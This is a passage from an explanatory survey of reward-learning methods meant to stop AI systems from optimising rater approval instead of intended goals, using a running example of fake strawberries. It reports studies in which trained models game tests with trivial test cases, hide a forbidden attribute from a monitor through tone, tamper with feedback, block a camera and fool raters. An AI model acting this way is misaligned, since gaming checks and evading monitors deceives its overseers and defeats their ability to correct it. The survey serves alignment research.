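Most experiments since then train a probe on a language model's internal activity and test whether the probe can identify the truth when the model's own answer is wrong. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe without human labels, so it had no human answers to imitate. They showed a model each question with a "yes" answer and with a "no" answer, and trained the probe to give the two versions probabilities that added up to one and were not both near one half. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average 4% more accurate than the models' direct answers.

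However, a person's opinion, like the truth, can be "yes" or "no" but not both. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues proved that arbitrary features unrelated to knowledge can meet the method's consistency condition. They also added the opinion of a character called Alice to the questions, and the probe often tracked her opinion instead of the right answer, which is close to finding a human simulator.

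Mallen and colleagues (2023) obtained better results with labels in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt, then tested how well probes could still separate true statements from false ones. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75% when the questions were harder than those used to train it. This suggests that answers people can check may help to extract answers they can't check. But the researchers had taught the models to answer wrongly when one name appeared, and the models kept a correct way of answering for other contexts. A system trained on approval might not keep its correct and incorrect ways of answering so separate.

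*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Roger and colleagues, studies a setting closer to the vault example. They built four text datasets in which several measurements indicate whether an outcome occurred, but tampering can make all the measurements positive even when it didn't. A detector has to tell real successes from tampering without trusted labels for the cases where every measurement is positive. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

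## Collecting ratings and training the reward model

Belief models and probes are meant to recover the truth from ratings that people have already given. Designers can also choose which cases people rate and how the reward model learns from their answers. Discriminating cases matter most. In these, an item has the intended property but not a rival one, or the reverse. For example, to learn whether a rater wants strawberries or things that look like them, designers can show her a plastic strawberry that has been cut open so she can see it's fake. A real strawberry wouldn't help, because she would approve it either way.

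### What one comparison is worth

Suppose two hypotheses disagree about which of two objects the rater will choose. Each allows for 10% noise, so it gives a probability of 0.9 to the choice it predicts and 0.1 to the other. A choice that agrees with the intended property multiplies the odds in its favour by 9, which is $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits of evidence. A choice that agrees with the rival divides the odds by 9. If the rater sides with the intended property with probability $q$, the average evidence for it is

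$$q \log_2 9 - (1-q)\log_2 9 = (2q-1) \times 3.17 \text{ bits per comparison}$$

At $q = 0.9$, each comparison that discriminates between the hypotheses gives 2.54 bits of evidence. A learner that starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the intended property needs about 10 bits to reach even odds, which takes four such comparisons on average. If only one comparison in a hundred discriminates between the hypotheses, the learner needs about 400 comparisons in total.

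At $q = 0.5$, no number of ratings provides any evidence. At $q = 0.3$, each comparison gives −1.27 bits, so eight of them shift the odds by about 1,000 to 1 in the wrong direction. If fakes usually fool the rater, collecting more of her ratings strengthens the evidence for the wrong answer.

The mix of cases therefore matters. Suppose the rater judges 90% of cut-open fakes correctly but only 30% of whole ones. Her ratings favour "it is a strawberry" over "it has the colour and shape of a strawberry" only if more than a third of the fakes are cut open.

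The same calculation applies to answer length. Suppose raters compare short, correct answers with long, wrong ones. If they choose the correct answer 90% of the time, their choices soon rule out "longer is better". If the long answers impress them and they choose those 70% of the time, their choices support that rule, and a reward model that learns it has correctly learned what they approve of.

"The rater approves of it" can never lose this kind of comparison. When it is the rival, $q$ is 0 and each discriminating case gives −3.17 bits.

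### Asking questions that discriminate

Designers can collect fewer ratings by choosing comparisons that rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) does this for rewards that are weighted sums of measurable outcomes, such as the time and cost of a trip. Each answer excludes some of the possible weights. If someone prefers a free 30-minute trip to a 20-minute trip that costs $5, then ten minutes are worth less than $5 to them. The method generates pairs of outcomes so that either answer removes a large share of the remaining weights.

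When time and cost are the only outcomes, their weights can be expressed as an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. If each answer halves the range, seven answers narrow it to less than one degree. With $n$ outcomes, the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to $n$ times the logarithm of the precision the designers want.

Because the pairs are hypothetical, the designer can tell the rater facts that she couldn't observe. For example, the designer could ask whether she would rather have a real strawberry or a plastic copy that nobody will ever detect. She can answer without inspecting anything, so her $q$ may be high even if the plastic copy would fool her.

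But the method treats every answer as a fixed constraint, so one mistaken answer can permanently exclude the right weights. The system also needs a way to measure whether a strawberry is real. When an outcome can't be observed during training, Shi and Knox suggest measuring something earlier in the causal chain. For a strawberry, that could be a receipt from the farm, which doesn't depend on the rater's eyesight but is still a proxy. In one of their own examples, they measure passengers' discomfort by passenger satisfaction, which brings approval back into the reward.

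Good questions don't help if reward learning relies on a wrong assumption about how people answer them. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike it and want to be healthy. Standard reward learning assumes that people choose between clips by the reward within each clip. Marklund and colleagues study people who also consider what they expect to happen afterwards. They prove that if these people compare single steps from the same starting point, and the comparisons connect all the states, then even with unlimited data the learned reward for each state equals its expected future value, up to a constant.

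Confusing means with ends can make a system perform badly. Suppose a system can reach a goal worth 20 once every 100 steps, but must pass through an unpleasant state worth −1 on the way. Repeating the trip earns 0.19 per step. If the learned reward gives the unpleasant state +1 because raters see it as progress, the system does best by staying there, earning 1 per step under the learned reward but −1 under the true one. Marklund and colleagues prove that in a small environment with this structure, even slight confusion of means and ends can lead to the worst possible policy.

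### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers make a similar mistake when they write a reward themselves, because they usually have only a few situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. In the paper's example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt to grass. She forgets that the robot might meet lava, so her reward doesn't penalise crossing lava.

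Let $w$ be a possible set of true weights on features such as dirt, grass and lava, and let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights the engineer wrote. The method works out how a robot following $\tilde{w}$ would behave in the training environment and records the average amount of each feature it encounters, $\tilde{\phi}$. It then assumes that she is more likely to write a reward if this behaviour is good by her true standards:

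$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde{\phi}}$$

A higher $\beta$ means that she is better at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible set of true weights:

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde{\phi}}}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

$Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written. The training environment has no lava, so the robot would never touch lava there under any of these rewards. Her choice therefore leaves the robot as uncertain as before about how bad lava is.

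The robot then chooses the path with the best result under the worst plausible weights. Suppose lava could be worth −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a shortcut across one square of lava saves steps worth 0.2. A robot that maximised its average reward would take the shortcut, because lava is worth 0 on average. In the worst case the shortcut loses 0.8, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes around.

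Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The cautious robot avoided lava better than one that took the written reward literally. In another test, two sensors whose readings had always matched in training gave different readings for lava. One registered it as a target and the other as grass. The cautious robot tended to go to the real target, where the readings matched. All the methods did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that could recognize only dirt, grass and targets, because it could label lava as a target.

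Inverse reward design hedges between properties that went together in training, without ruling out any candidate reward outright. This protects against a proxy such as a single sensor, but it also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. The method can't work well unless the candidates include something close to the true reward. It also assumes that designers don't make systematic mistakes, which isn't true when the reward is human approval.

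Suppose the designers write "the button goes down" as the reward, and no fakes appear in training. "Strawberry" would have led to the same behaviour, so the method keeps both as possibilities, and a cautious system delivers a real strawberry that also gets a press. Now suppose "the button goes down" led the system to make fakes in training. The method then treats the designers' choice of that reward as evidence that they don't mind fakes. Assume that these are the only two rewards they could write, that a result they want is worth 1, and that $\beta = 3$. Designers who want strawberries would write "the button goes down" about 5% of the time, and designers who want presses would write it 50% of the time, so the written reward is evidence of about 10.5 to 1 that they want presses.

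### Keeping several hypotheses and asking

A system that is unsure what its designers meant can also ask them. Stuart Armstrong, who coauthored the result about inferring preferences from behaviour, calls his version of this approach "concept extrapolation". It means extending a concept to new situations where features that used to occur together no longer do.

In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes a set of images in which all the pictures of smiling people have "happy" written on them and all the pictures of unsmiling people have "sad". A system that learns from these labels and can edit text might write "happy" on an unsmiling face. Armstrong wants the system to detect that the face and the word can now differ, and to produce one candidate reward based on the face and another based on the word.

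Unlabelled data can show which hypotheses are worth considering. In Armstrong's example, images show two identical digits, one above the other. Any stroke of either digit could determine the label, so there are hundreds of hypotheses. Once the system sees unlabelled images with a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between the top digit and the bottom one.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the approach on a video game of that name, in which the player must collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere. The system explored 50 of these levels without receiving any reward, then compared what it saw with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. It produced two hypotheses about the reward, which matched "go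 right" and "get the coin". A person looked at a high-scoring image for each and chose the one that matched "get the coin". The system then trained on the new levels using its own estimate of that reward.

| System | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Maximises the average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| Asks a person which hypothesis is right | 71.70% |

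A single answer was enough to choose between the hypotheses. Part of the gain over standard training may come from extra practice, because the standard system never trained on levels where the coin had moved. The algorithm is proprietary, several of the researchers worked for the company that owns it, and the experiment covers only one game.

Averaging over hypotheses about what is rewarded is riskier than planning for the worst one. Suppose "strawberry" and "press" are equally likely, a fake always gets a press, and an attempt to deliver a real strawberry succeeds 40% of the time. The attempt scores 0.4 under both hypotheses. The fake scores 0 under "strawberry" and 1 under "press", so a system that averages them gives it 0.5 and chooses it. A system that scores each option by its worst case gives the fake 0 and the attempt 0.4, so it tries to deliver a real strawberry.

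Asking a person can rule out any proxy that she recognises as wrong when she sees an example. To distinguish "strawberry" from "looks like a strawberry", the system has to show her a fake in a way that reveals it is fake. Armstrong accepts that pursuing the reward signal itself "is always the best explanation for the training data", but he believes that designers could rule this hypothesis out relatively easily and that the next best candidate would be close to what they want. In the AXRP interview he calls this a strong belief that he has not proved. If he is right, designers can rule out approval as the goal because they already know they don't want it, even if no rating counts against it.

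### Searching for situations that reveal a proxy

A system can still learn a proxy if training too rarely includes cases that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in one maze out of 1,000, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.1% of the possible reward, and training may stop before it corrects such a small loss.

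Their solution is to train on the situations where the system does worst compared with what was possible. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a situation $\theta$ is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V$ is the expected reward. An adversary, which is a second program, chooses situations with high regret, and the policy trains on them. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary picks mazes where the cheese is far from the corner, and going to the corner stops working.

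Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works under ideal conditions. Because the policy can observe which situation it is in, some policy makes the best choice in every situation and has zero regret. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every situation, including those that are rare in training. Ordinary training has no such guarantee, because a policy that pursues only the proxy can come within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward if discriminating situations make up no more than $\varepsilon$ of the training set.

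They tested this in three kinds of maze. Ordinary training needed about 10% of the mazes to be discriminating cases in two kinds and about 1% in the third. When the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method they tried succeeded with 1%. Training with an adversary that could edit mazes and knew the best possible score in each one worked in all three kinds, even when only 0.001% of the original mazes were discriminating cases. But when the adversary had to estimate the best score from experience, this method did worse than ordinary training in the most complicated kind, where the mouse collects keys to open chests.

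The method can remove a proxy that fails only in rare situations, provided the reward is right in those situations, an assumption that Abdel Sadek and colleagues state explicitly. Training on approval violates this assumption whenever a fake fools the rater, because the fake's measured regret is then zero.

Selecting situations for high regret can even lead the system to deceive. The rater described earlier scores an apparent strawberry at 0.925 and an empty pedestal at 0. An honest system that can't find a strawberry leaves the pedestal empty, so its regret, measured in approval, is 0.925. The adversary would therefore choose more situations without strawberries, and the system would learn to make fakes sooner than in ordinary training.

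### Getting more from the same ratings

Some methods leave the ratings as they are and change how the reward model learns from them. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, make the model compress each response into a summary that keeps only what helps to predict the ratings. Let $X$ be the pair of responses, $Y$ the rater's choice and $S$ the summary. Training aims for

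$$\max\; I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures in bits how much information one variable contains about another. The first term rewards the model for keeping information about the choice, and the second penalises it for keeping anything else about the responses. This can remove accidental features, such as a phrase that happened to appear in a few preferred answers.

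Miao and colleagues trained four language models with such reward models, and GPT-4 judged the results. On helpfulness questions, their version of Llama 2 7B beat one trained with a standard reward model 58.5% of the time, lost 13.9% and tied the rest. The result was less clear when the standard version also had a penalty for moving away from the original model. On harmlessness questions for Qwen2.5-7B, the new method won 29.7% of comparisons with that version and lost 37.8%. Adding a penalty for responses whose summaries were unusually far from those of the original model raised wins to 33.9% and reduced losses to 27.1%.

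However, the method can't remove approval. In the earlier set of 1,000 labelled events, knowing whether an object is a strawberry gives 0.81 bits about whether the button goes down. Knowing what the rater believes gives 0.96 bits, and knowing whether she presses gives 1.00. A summary containing only her choice would be perfect by the method's own standard, because it would contain all the information about $Y$ and nothing else about $X$. If raters really prefer long answers, the summary also keeps length.

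Another weakness of a fixed reward model is that the policy moves away from the responses it was trained on. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model during training without collecting new ratings. They give more weight to old comparisons whose responses the current policy $\pi^i$ would be likely to write. The weight for a pair of responses $a$ and $b$ to a prompt $s$ is

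$$\frac{\pi^i(a \mid s)\,\pi^i(b \mid s)}{\pi^1(a \mid s)\,\pi^1(b \mid s)}$$

where $\pi^1$ is the model that wrote them. If the current policy is three times as likely to write each response, the pair counts nine times as much.

Ackermann and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. It scored a small language model's summaries higher than reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary training and 73.6% after two rounds of correction. The weights may not explain most of this gain, because the researchers also changed the usual penalty to keep the policy close to its most recent version instead of the original model. In a single run, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. They also raised the weights to the power of 0.001 to keep them stable, which reduces a weight of one million to about 1.014.

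Off-policy correction can fix a reward model that is inaccurate because the relevant comparisons were rare, but it can't supply missing comparisons. If fakes in the old data fooled the rater, and the policy now makes more fakes, the correction gives those mistaken ratings more weight.

### Combining reward models

Designers can also train several reward models and combine their scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) lists methods that use the average and more cautious ones that use a lower confidence bound, which is a score reduced to allow for uncertainty. If five models score a plastic strawberry at 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, a system that uses the average gives it 0.6, while one that uses the lowest score gives it 0.1. Combining scores reduces errors that differ from one model to the next.

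The benefit shrinks if the models make similar errors. If each of $n$ models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, ten models are only as good as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of models can do better than two independent ones.

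*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles often reduce over-optimisation, especially when their members already differ before training on ratings. It also cites a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that errors shared by all the models remain. Comparisons by Miao and colleagues also suggest that averaging several models fixes some of the problems. With Mistral-7B on helpfulness questions, their method beat a standard reward model 75.5% of the time, but beat an average of several models only 40.3% of the time.

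Reward models trained on the same person's ratings all learn that person's mistakes. If a rater always mistakes plastic strawberries for real ones, five models trained on her ratings may all score the plastic ones at 0.9, and neither the average nor the lowest score will reveal the problem. Models trained on different people's ratings share fewer errors, but a good enough fake can fool everyone who only looks at it.

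Researchers already use disagreement between reward models to choose what to rate next. This is still useful because it tends to pick out cases where the existing ratings allow different generalisations. But if all the models have learned to predict approval, their disagreements won't reveal it.

### Changing one feature at a time

If good answers in the training set tend to contain bullet points, a reward model may learn to reward bullet points. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) addresses this by adding artificial comparisons to the training set. A language model identifies the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to make one of these attributes better or worse. In each comparison between an original and its rewrite, the version that is better on that attribute is labeled as preferred.

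Rewriting an answer can accidentally change other features. A more accurate version may also be longer. The method therefore adds neutral pairs, in which two answers to one question are placed under an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful there, so the pair is labeled a tie. This trains the reward model to give no credit for features such as bullet points unless the content is relevant.

A common way to train on a tie is to count it as half a win for each side. If $d$ is the difference between the two scores, the loss is

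$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d)$$

If raters prefer an answer with bullet points to one without them half the time, the reward model's average loss is lowest, at 0.69, when it gives both answers the same score. Scoring the answer with bullet points two points higher raises the average loss to 1.13, so training reduces the difference.

With enough artificial pairs, this approach can remove the reward model's bias towards length, formatting and other features of style, even if the original raters shared that bias. This works because the new labels depend on how each pair was made, not on how it looks to a rater. In the strawberry example, the placer could swap a real strawberry for a plastic copy of the same colour and shape and record which is which. The fake would get a negative label even if it would have fooled the rater.

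The labels are only as good as the language model's list of attributes and its rewrites. If the language model does not distinguish accuracy from a confident tone, the reward model will learn the same confusion from the added pairs. A rewrite meant to improve accuracy can also introduce a new error, and the label will still mark the rewrite as the better answer.

### Splitting approval into named criteria

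A single rating doesn't reveal why the rater approved. A rubric replaces it with a list of criteria, such as "names the correct drug" and "warns about side effects", and a judge decides whether an answer meets each one. The reward combines these decisions, usually as a weighted average:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and $w_j$ is the importance of that criterion. As *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out, checking an answer against a known solution is the special case with a single criterion that a program can verify.

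Rubrics can stop length or charm from raising the whole score, because the judge has to check for specific things. But badly chosen weights can still let a fake outscore an honest attempt. Suppose a rubric for strawberries gives equal weight to five criteria: colour, shape, seeds, leaves and being real fruit. A plastic copy scores 0.8 even if the judge correctly fails it on the last one. An honest attempt that scores 1 70% of the time and 0 otherwise averages only 0.7. The designers can fix this by giving a score of zero to anything that fails an essential criterion.

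Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how far rubric scores can differ from actual quality in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained language models on medical and scientific questions using one AI judge, then evaluated the results with a panel of three advanced models from different families. With weak judges, the training reward rose a lot, but the panel didn't confirm the gains. The trained models had learned to get credit for meeting only part of a criterion with several requirements, for implying points they never made, and for content that only roughly matched the topic.

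Stronger judges greatly reduced these failures but didn't eliminate them, and better judging couldn't make up for an incomplete rubric. When the rubric left out important ways to fail, training made the model better at what the rubric listed but worse overall. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without one preferred the model from before training.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measured quality independently of the training judge and its rubrics, and found a similar gap late in training. A designer who looks only at the training reward would see steady progress while quality gets worse. The paper proposes changing the rubric during training so that a model can't satisfy it with a fixed template.

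*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) limits what the judge can get wrong. A program checks as many criteria as possible, and the judge sees only the material needed for each remaining criterion. For example, a judge checking whether an answer cites a source isn't shown its confident opening paragraph, so the paragraph can't influence that decision. This removes some of the features that might sway a judge, but the remaining criteria still depend on the judge's approval.

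### Whether any of these methods can rule out approval

Which proxies these methods remove depends on where the labels come from. It seems reasonable to expect them to remove proxies such as length and style but not approval, though there are exceptions to both. If raters prefer long answers even when they are worse, any method that relies on their ratings will learn to favor length. And some methods can counteract a particular rater's approval because they use information other than her judgment of the result.

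| Method | Rivals it can remove | What could count against the rater's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen comparisons | Proxies that the rater rejects when she sees the difference | Questions that state facts she can't see |
| Inverse reward design | None outright, but it hedges between properties that matched in training | A worst case in which only real strawberries count |
| Several hypotheses | Proxies that a person recognises from an example | Designers who reject the hypothesis in advance |
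| Minimax regret | Proxies that fail only in rare situations | Nothing, if approval is the reward |
| Information bottleneck | Features that don't help to predict ratings | Nothing |
| Off-policy correction | Errors on responses that were rare in the ratings | Nothing |
| Ensembles | Errors that differ between reward models | Nothing, if the models learn from the same ratings |
| Edited answers | Features of style, including ones that raters like | Labels that follow from how someone made the pair |
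| Rubrics | A good overall impression without specific merits | Criteria that a program can check |

The thousand labelled events show how much outside information a designer might need. Fifteen of them were fakes that fooled the rater. If the hypotheses "strawberry" and "the rater takes it for a strawberry" each allow 10% label noise, those fakes give 47.5 bits of evidence against "strawberry". Suppose the placer adds convincing fakes and labels them from her own records, which are right 98% of the time. Each gives 3.04 bits in favour of "strawberry", so she needs 16 to outweigh the original fifteen. If she also has records for those fifteen, correcting their labels is easier and turns the evidence against "strawberry" into evidence for it.

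The placer's records, like the botanist's verdicts in the earlier example, can rule out the rater's approval as the goal, but not approval by whoever supplies the labels. They make that second goal harder to satisfy without a strawberry, because the system would have to fool the placer, who knows where each object came from, or change her records.

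## Choosing what the rater approves and when

Even when the labels are correct, a system can gain by influencing the rater who supplies them. Some designs keep approval as the reward but reduce what the system gains from this. The rater can judge proposed actions instead of finished outcomes, or judge an action that the system didn't take. Designers can also stop later ratings from counting towards the reward for earlier actions.

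### Approving actions instead of outcomes

When the rater judges outcomes, every action that leads to her approval earns reward, including one that deceives her. Paul Christiano proposed in 2014 that she judge the actions instead. In his example, described in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur estimates how an overseer called Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* expresses the same idea as a function $V(a)$, the extent to which the operator would consider action $a$ good "upon reflection".

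For example, the rater would probably reject the proposal "mould a strawberry out of plastic and put it on the pedestal", even if the finished copy would fool her. She would also reject a plan to build a robot that presses her button. But this protection depends on how the plan is described. If the proposal reads "put the red fruit from the drawer on the pedestal", she may approve the same plastic copy.

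Judging actions also limits what the system can achieve. Arthur acts only on plans that look good to both him and Hugh, so in chess he plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good. Christiano suggests raising this limit by having Arthur predict what Hugh would say after hours of thought, or with the help of assistants and powerful computers, which is possible because most of Hugh's ratings are hypothetical. He also suggests having Hugh rate small steps, such as which chess positions to examine next. A system built from billions of such steps could play much better than Hugh does. Christiano prefers that Hugh's reflection be limited to a few hours under normal conditions, because thinking for a very long time might change Hugh's priorities.

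The rating scale also affects which action Arthur chooses. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for an unnecessary detour and −100 for a collapse, crossing has an expected rating of −0.01, so Arthur takes the detour.

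Christiano expects approval-directed systems to fail gracefully. A bored overseer who rates carelessly would get a careless agent, whereas a system with a slightly wrong goal might work against its users. But he accepts that the overseer, Hugh, may give high ratings to actions he doesn't understand, and that an agent which maximises Hugh's ratings might find those actions. He proposes applying approval inside the agent as well, so that Hugh would endorse each step of its reasoning. The agent would then not search for mistakes in Hugh's ratings, because Hugh wouldn't approve of searching for them. Christiano thinks the most important open question is probably whether anyone can build a capable agent this way, without goal-directed parts. On Arbital, he records Yudkowsky's objection that the approach is too optimistic about robustness.

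Another problem arises when Arthur learns what Hugh approves of from actual ratings. Hugh may enter a rating after the action, and that rating then depends on what the action did to him. Christiano notes this and says he wouldn't use the method when the stakes are high.

### Rating an action that the system did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, address the case in which an action corrupts its own rating. One simple solution is to have a person rate every action before the system takes it, but the system would then have to wait for her at each step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait:

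1. In situation $s$, the system draws two actions independently from its policy $\pi$. One is the action $a$ that it will take, and the other is the query $k$.
2. It takes $a$, which may tamper with the feedback.
3. The rater says how good $k$ would have been in $s$, and the system receives her rating, possibly corrupted.
4. Training makes $k$ more or less likely according to that rating. It leaves $a$ alone.

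Suppose the system can fetch a strawberry, which the rater scores at 1, or hack the recording software, which she scores at 0. The hack adds 5 to the next rating that arrives. The system currently chooses each action half the time.

| | Average recorded rating for fetching | Average recorded rating for hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the action taken | 1 | 5 |
| Rating an independent query | 3.5 | 2.5 |

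In the first row, training favours the hack. In the second row, half the ratings for each query come after a hack, so both averages rise by 2.5 and fetching keeps its true lead of 1.

Uesato and colleagues prove this for corruption of the form

$$\tilde{d} = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$$

where $\delta$ is the rater's true approval, $s'$ is the situation after the action, and $c_{s'}$ is an offset that doesn't depend on the query. The policy changes in proportion to $\tilde{d}\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$, the rating times the direction that makes $k$ more likely. Because $a$ and $k$ are independent, the offset contributes its average times the average of $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$, which is always zero. The expected update is therefore the one that uncorrupted ratings would produce.

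The proof fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only the ratings of queries about themselves. If the hack adds 5 only to ratings of hacking, and the system hacks with probability $p$, the average recorded rating for hacking is $5p$. Fetching still scores 1, so training favours the hack if $p$ exceeds 20% and makes it rarer if $p$ is lower. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a similar guarantee holds when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but leave the proof to later work.

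The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. An episode counted as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, on rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
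| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with feedback the agent can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning estimates how good each action is and mostly takes the best one, while a policy gradient adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. With either method, agents trained on approval of their own actions showed most of the improvement over standard training even without decoupling. They considered only the next rating, so they tampered when they happened to pass the blocks but didn't go out of their way to reach them. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

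The experiment leaves out the hardest part of approval, because a network trained on the true rewards supplied accurate approval in place of a person. The proof assumes that the rater knows the environment well enough to judge an action's long-term effects. If she believes that a plastic strawberry is real, her true approval $\delta$ is already too high, and decoupling preserves the error. The method stops an action from changing the rating that reinforces it, but a persuasive query can still get approval it doesn't deserve. Decoupling also makes rating harder, since the rater has to imagine the results of an action the agent never took.

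### MONA: no credit for later reward

An action can also influence future ratings. Suppose the system can dim the lamp over the pedestal before it delivers anything. In good light the rater spots fakes, so the system does best with an honest attempt, which succeeds 70% of the time. In dim light a plastic copy always passes. If approval is worth 1, ordinary reinforcement learning assigns a value of 1 to dimming the lamp and 0.7 to leaving it on, because an action's value includes the approval that follows later.

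Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, break this connection. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary training chooses the action at step $i$ to maximise

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count less. MONA maximises only

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

Training proceeds as follows:

1. The system takes an action and receives the immediate reward $r^I_i$, which is often zero until the task is finished.
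2. An overseer judges how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. This judgement is the approval $r^A_i$.
3. Training strengthens or weakens the action according to the sum of the two.
4. The system moves to the next step, where the process repeats. No reward from that step counts towards the earlier action.

When asked about the lamp, the rater sees no reason to dim it and might score dimming it at 0.2 and leaving it on at 0.5. So the system leaves it on, even if nobody suspects a plan to use plastic. But if the lamp is already off, the system still gains by delivering a fake.

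Looking only one step ahead also avoids a problem that Marklund and colleagues describe, in which a system stays in an unpleasant state because raters see it as progress. Under MONA, the rater can rate a step highly just because it leads to something better, since the system never adds her scores together. It moves on as soon as she rates moving on above staying.

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step reward hacking, in which one bad action gets a high reward, from multi-step hacking, which takes at least two steps that would not succeed separately. MONA targets only multi-step hacking. They prove that MONA removes the incentive to control later states and rewards, but not the incentive to control the current approval, for example by making a rater believe that an action will turn out well.

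### Three tests of MONA

In the first test, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) turned a programming problem into ten test cases and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the test cases for validity and correctness, and the first model also earned reward for the share of tests its code passed. Ordinary training led the model to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. With the same feedback, the model trained with MONA earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The pattern held across ten runs of each method. Because the model was already good at programming, Farquhar and colleagues had told it to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it.

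In the second test, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, the right decision matched nationality every time but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. Both methods kept the monitor's penalty below 0.002 out of 1. Changing the nationality on an application sharply lowered the ordinary model's score but not MONA's. MONA reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

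The third environment was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earned 1 point, each move lost 0.01, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole, but the MONA agent didn't. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer planning horizon to finish the task, and with an even longer horizon it blocked the camera too. A less accurate overseer therefore leaves the designer a narrower range of horizons at which the agent completes the task without cheating.

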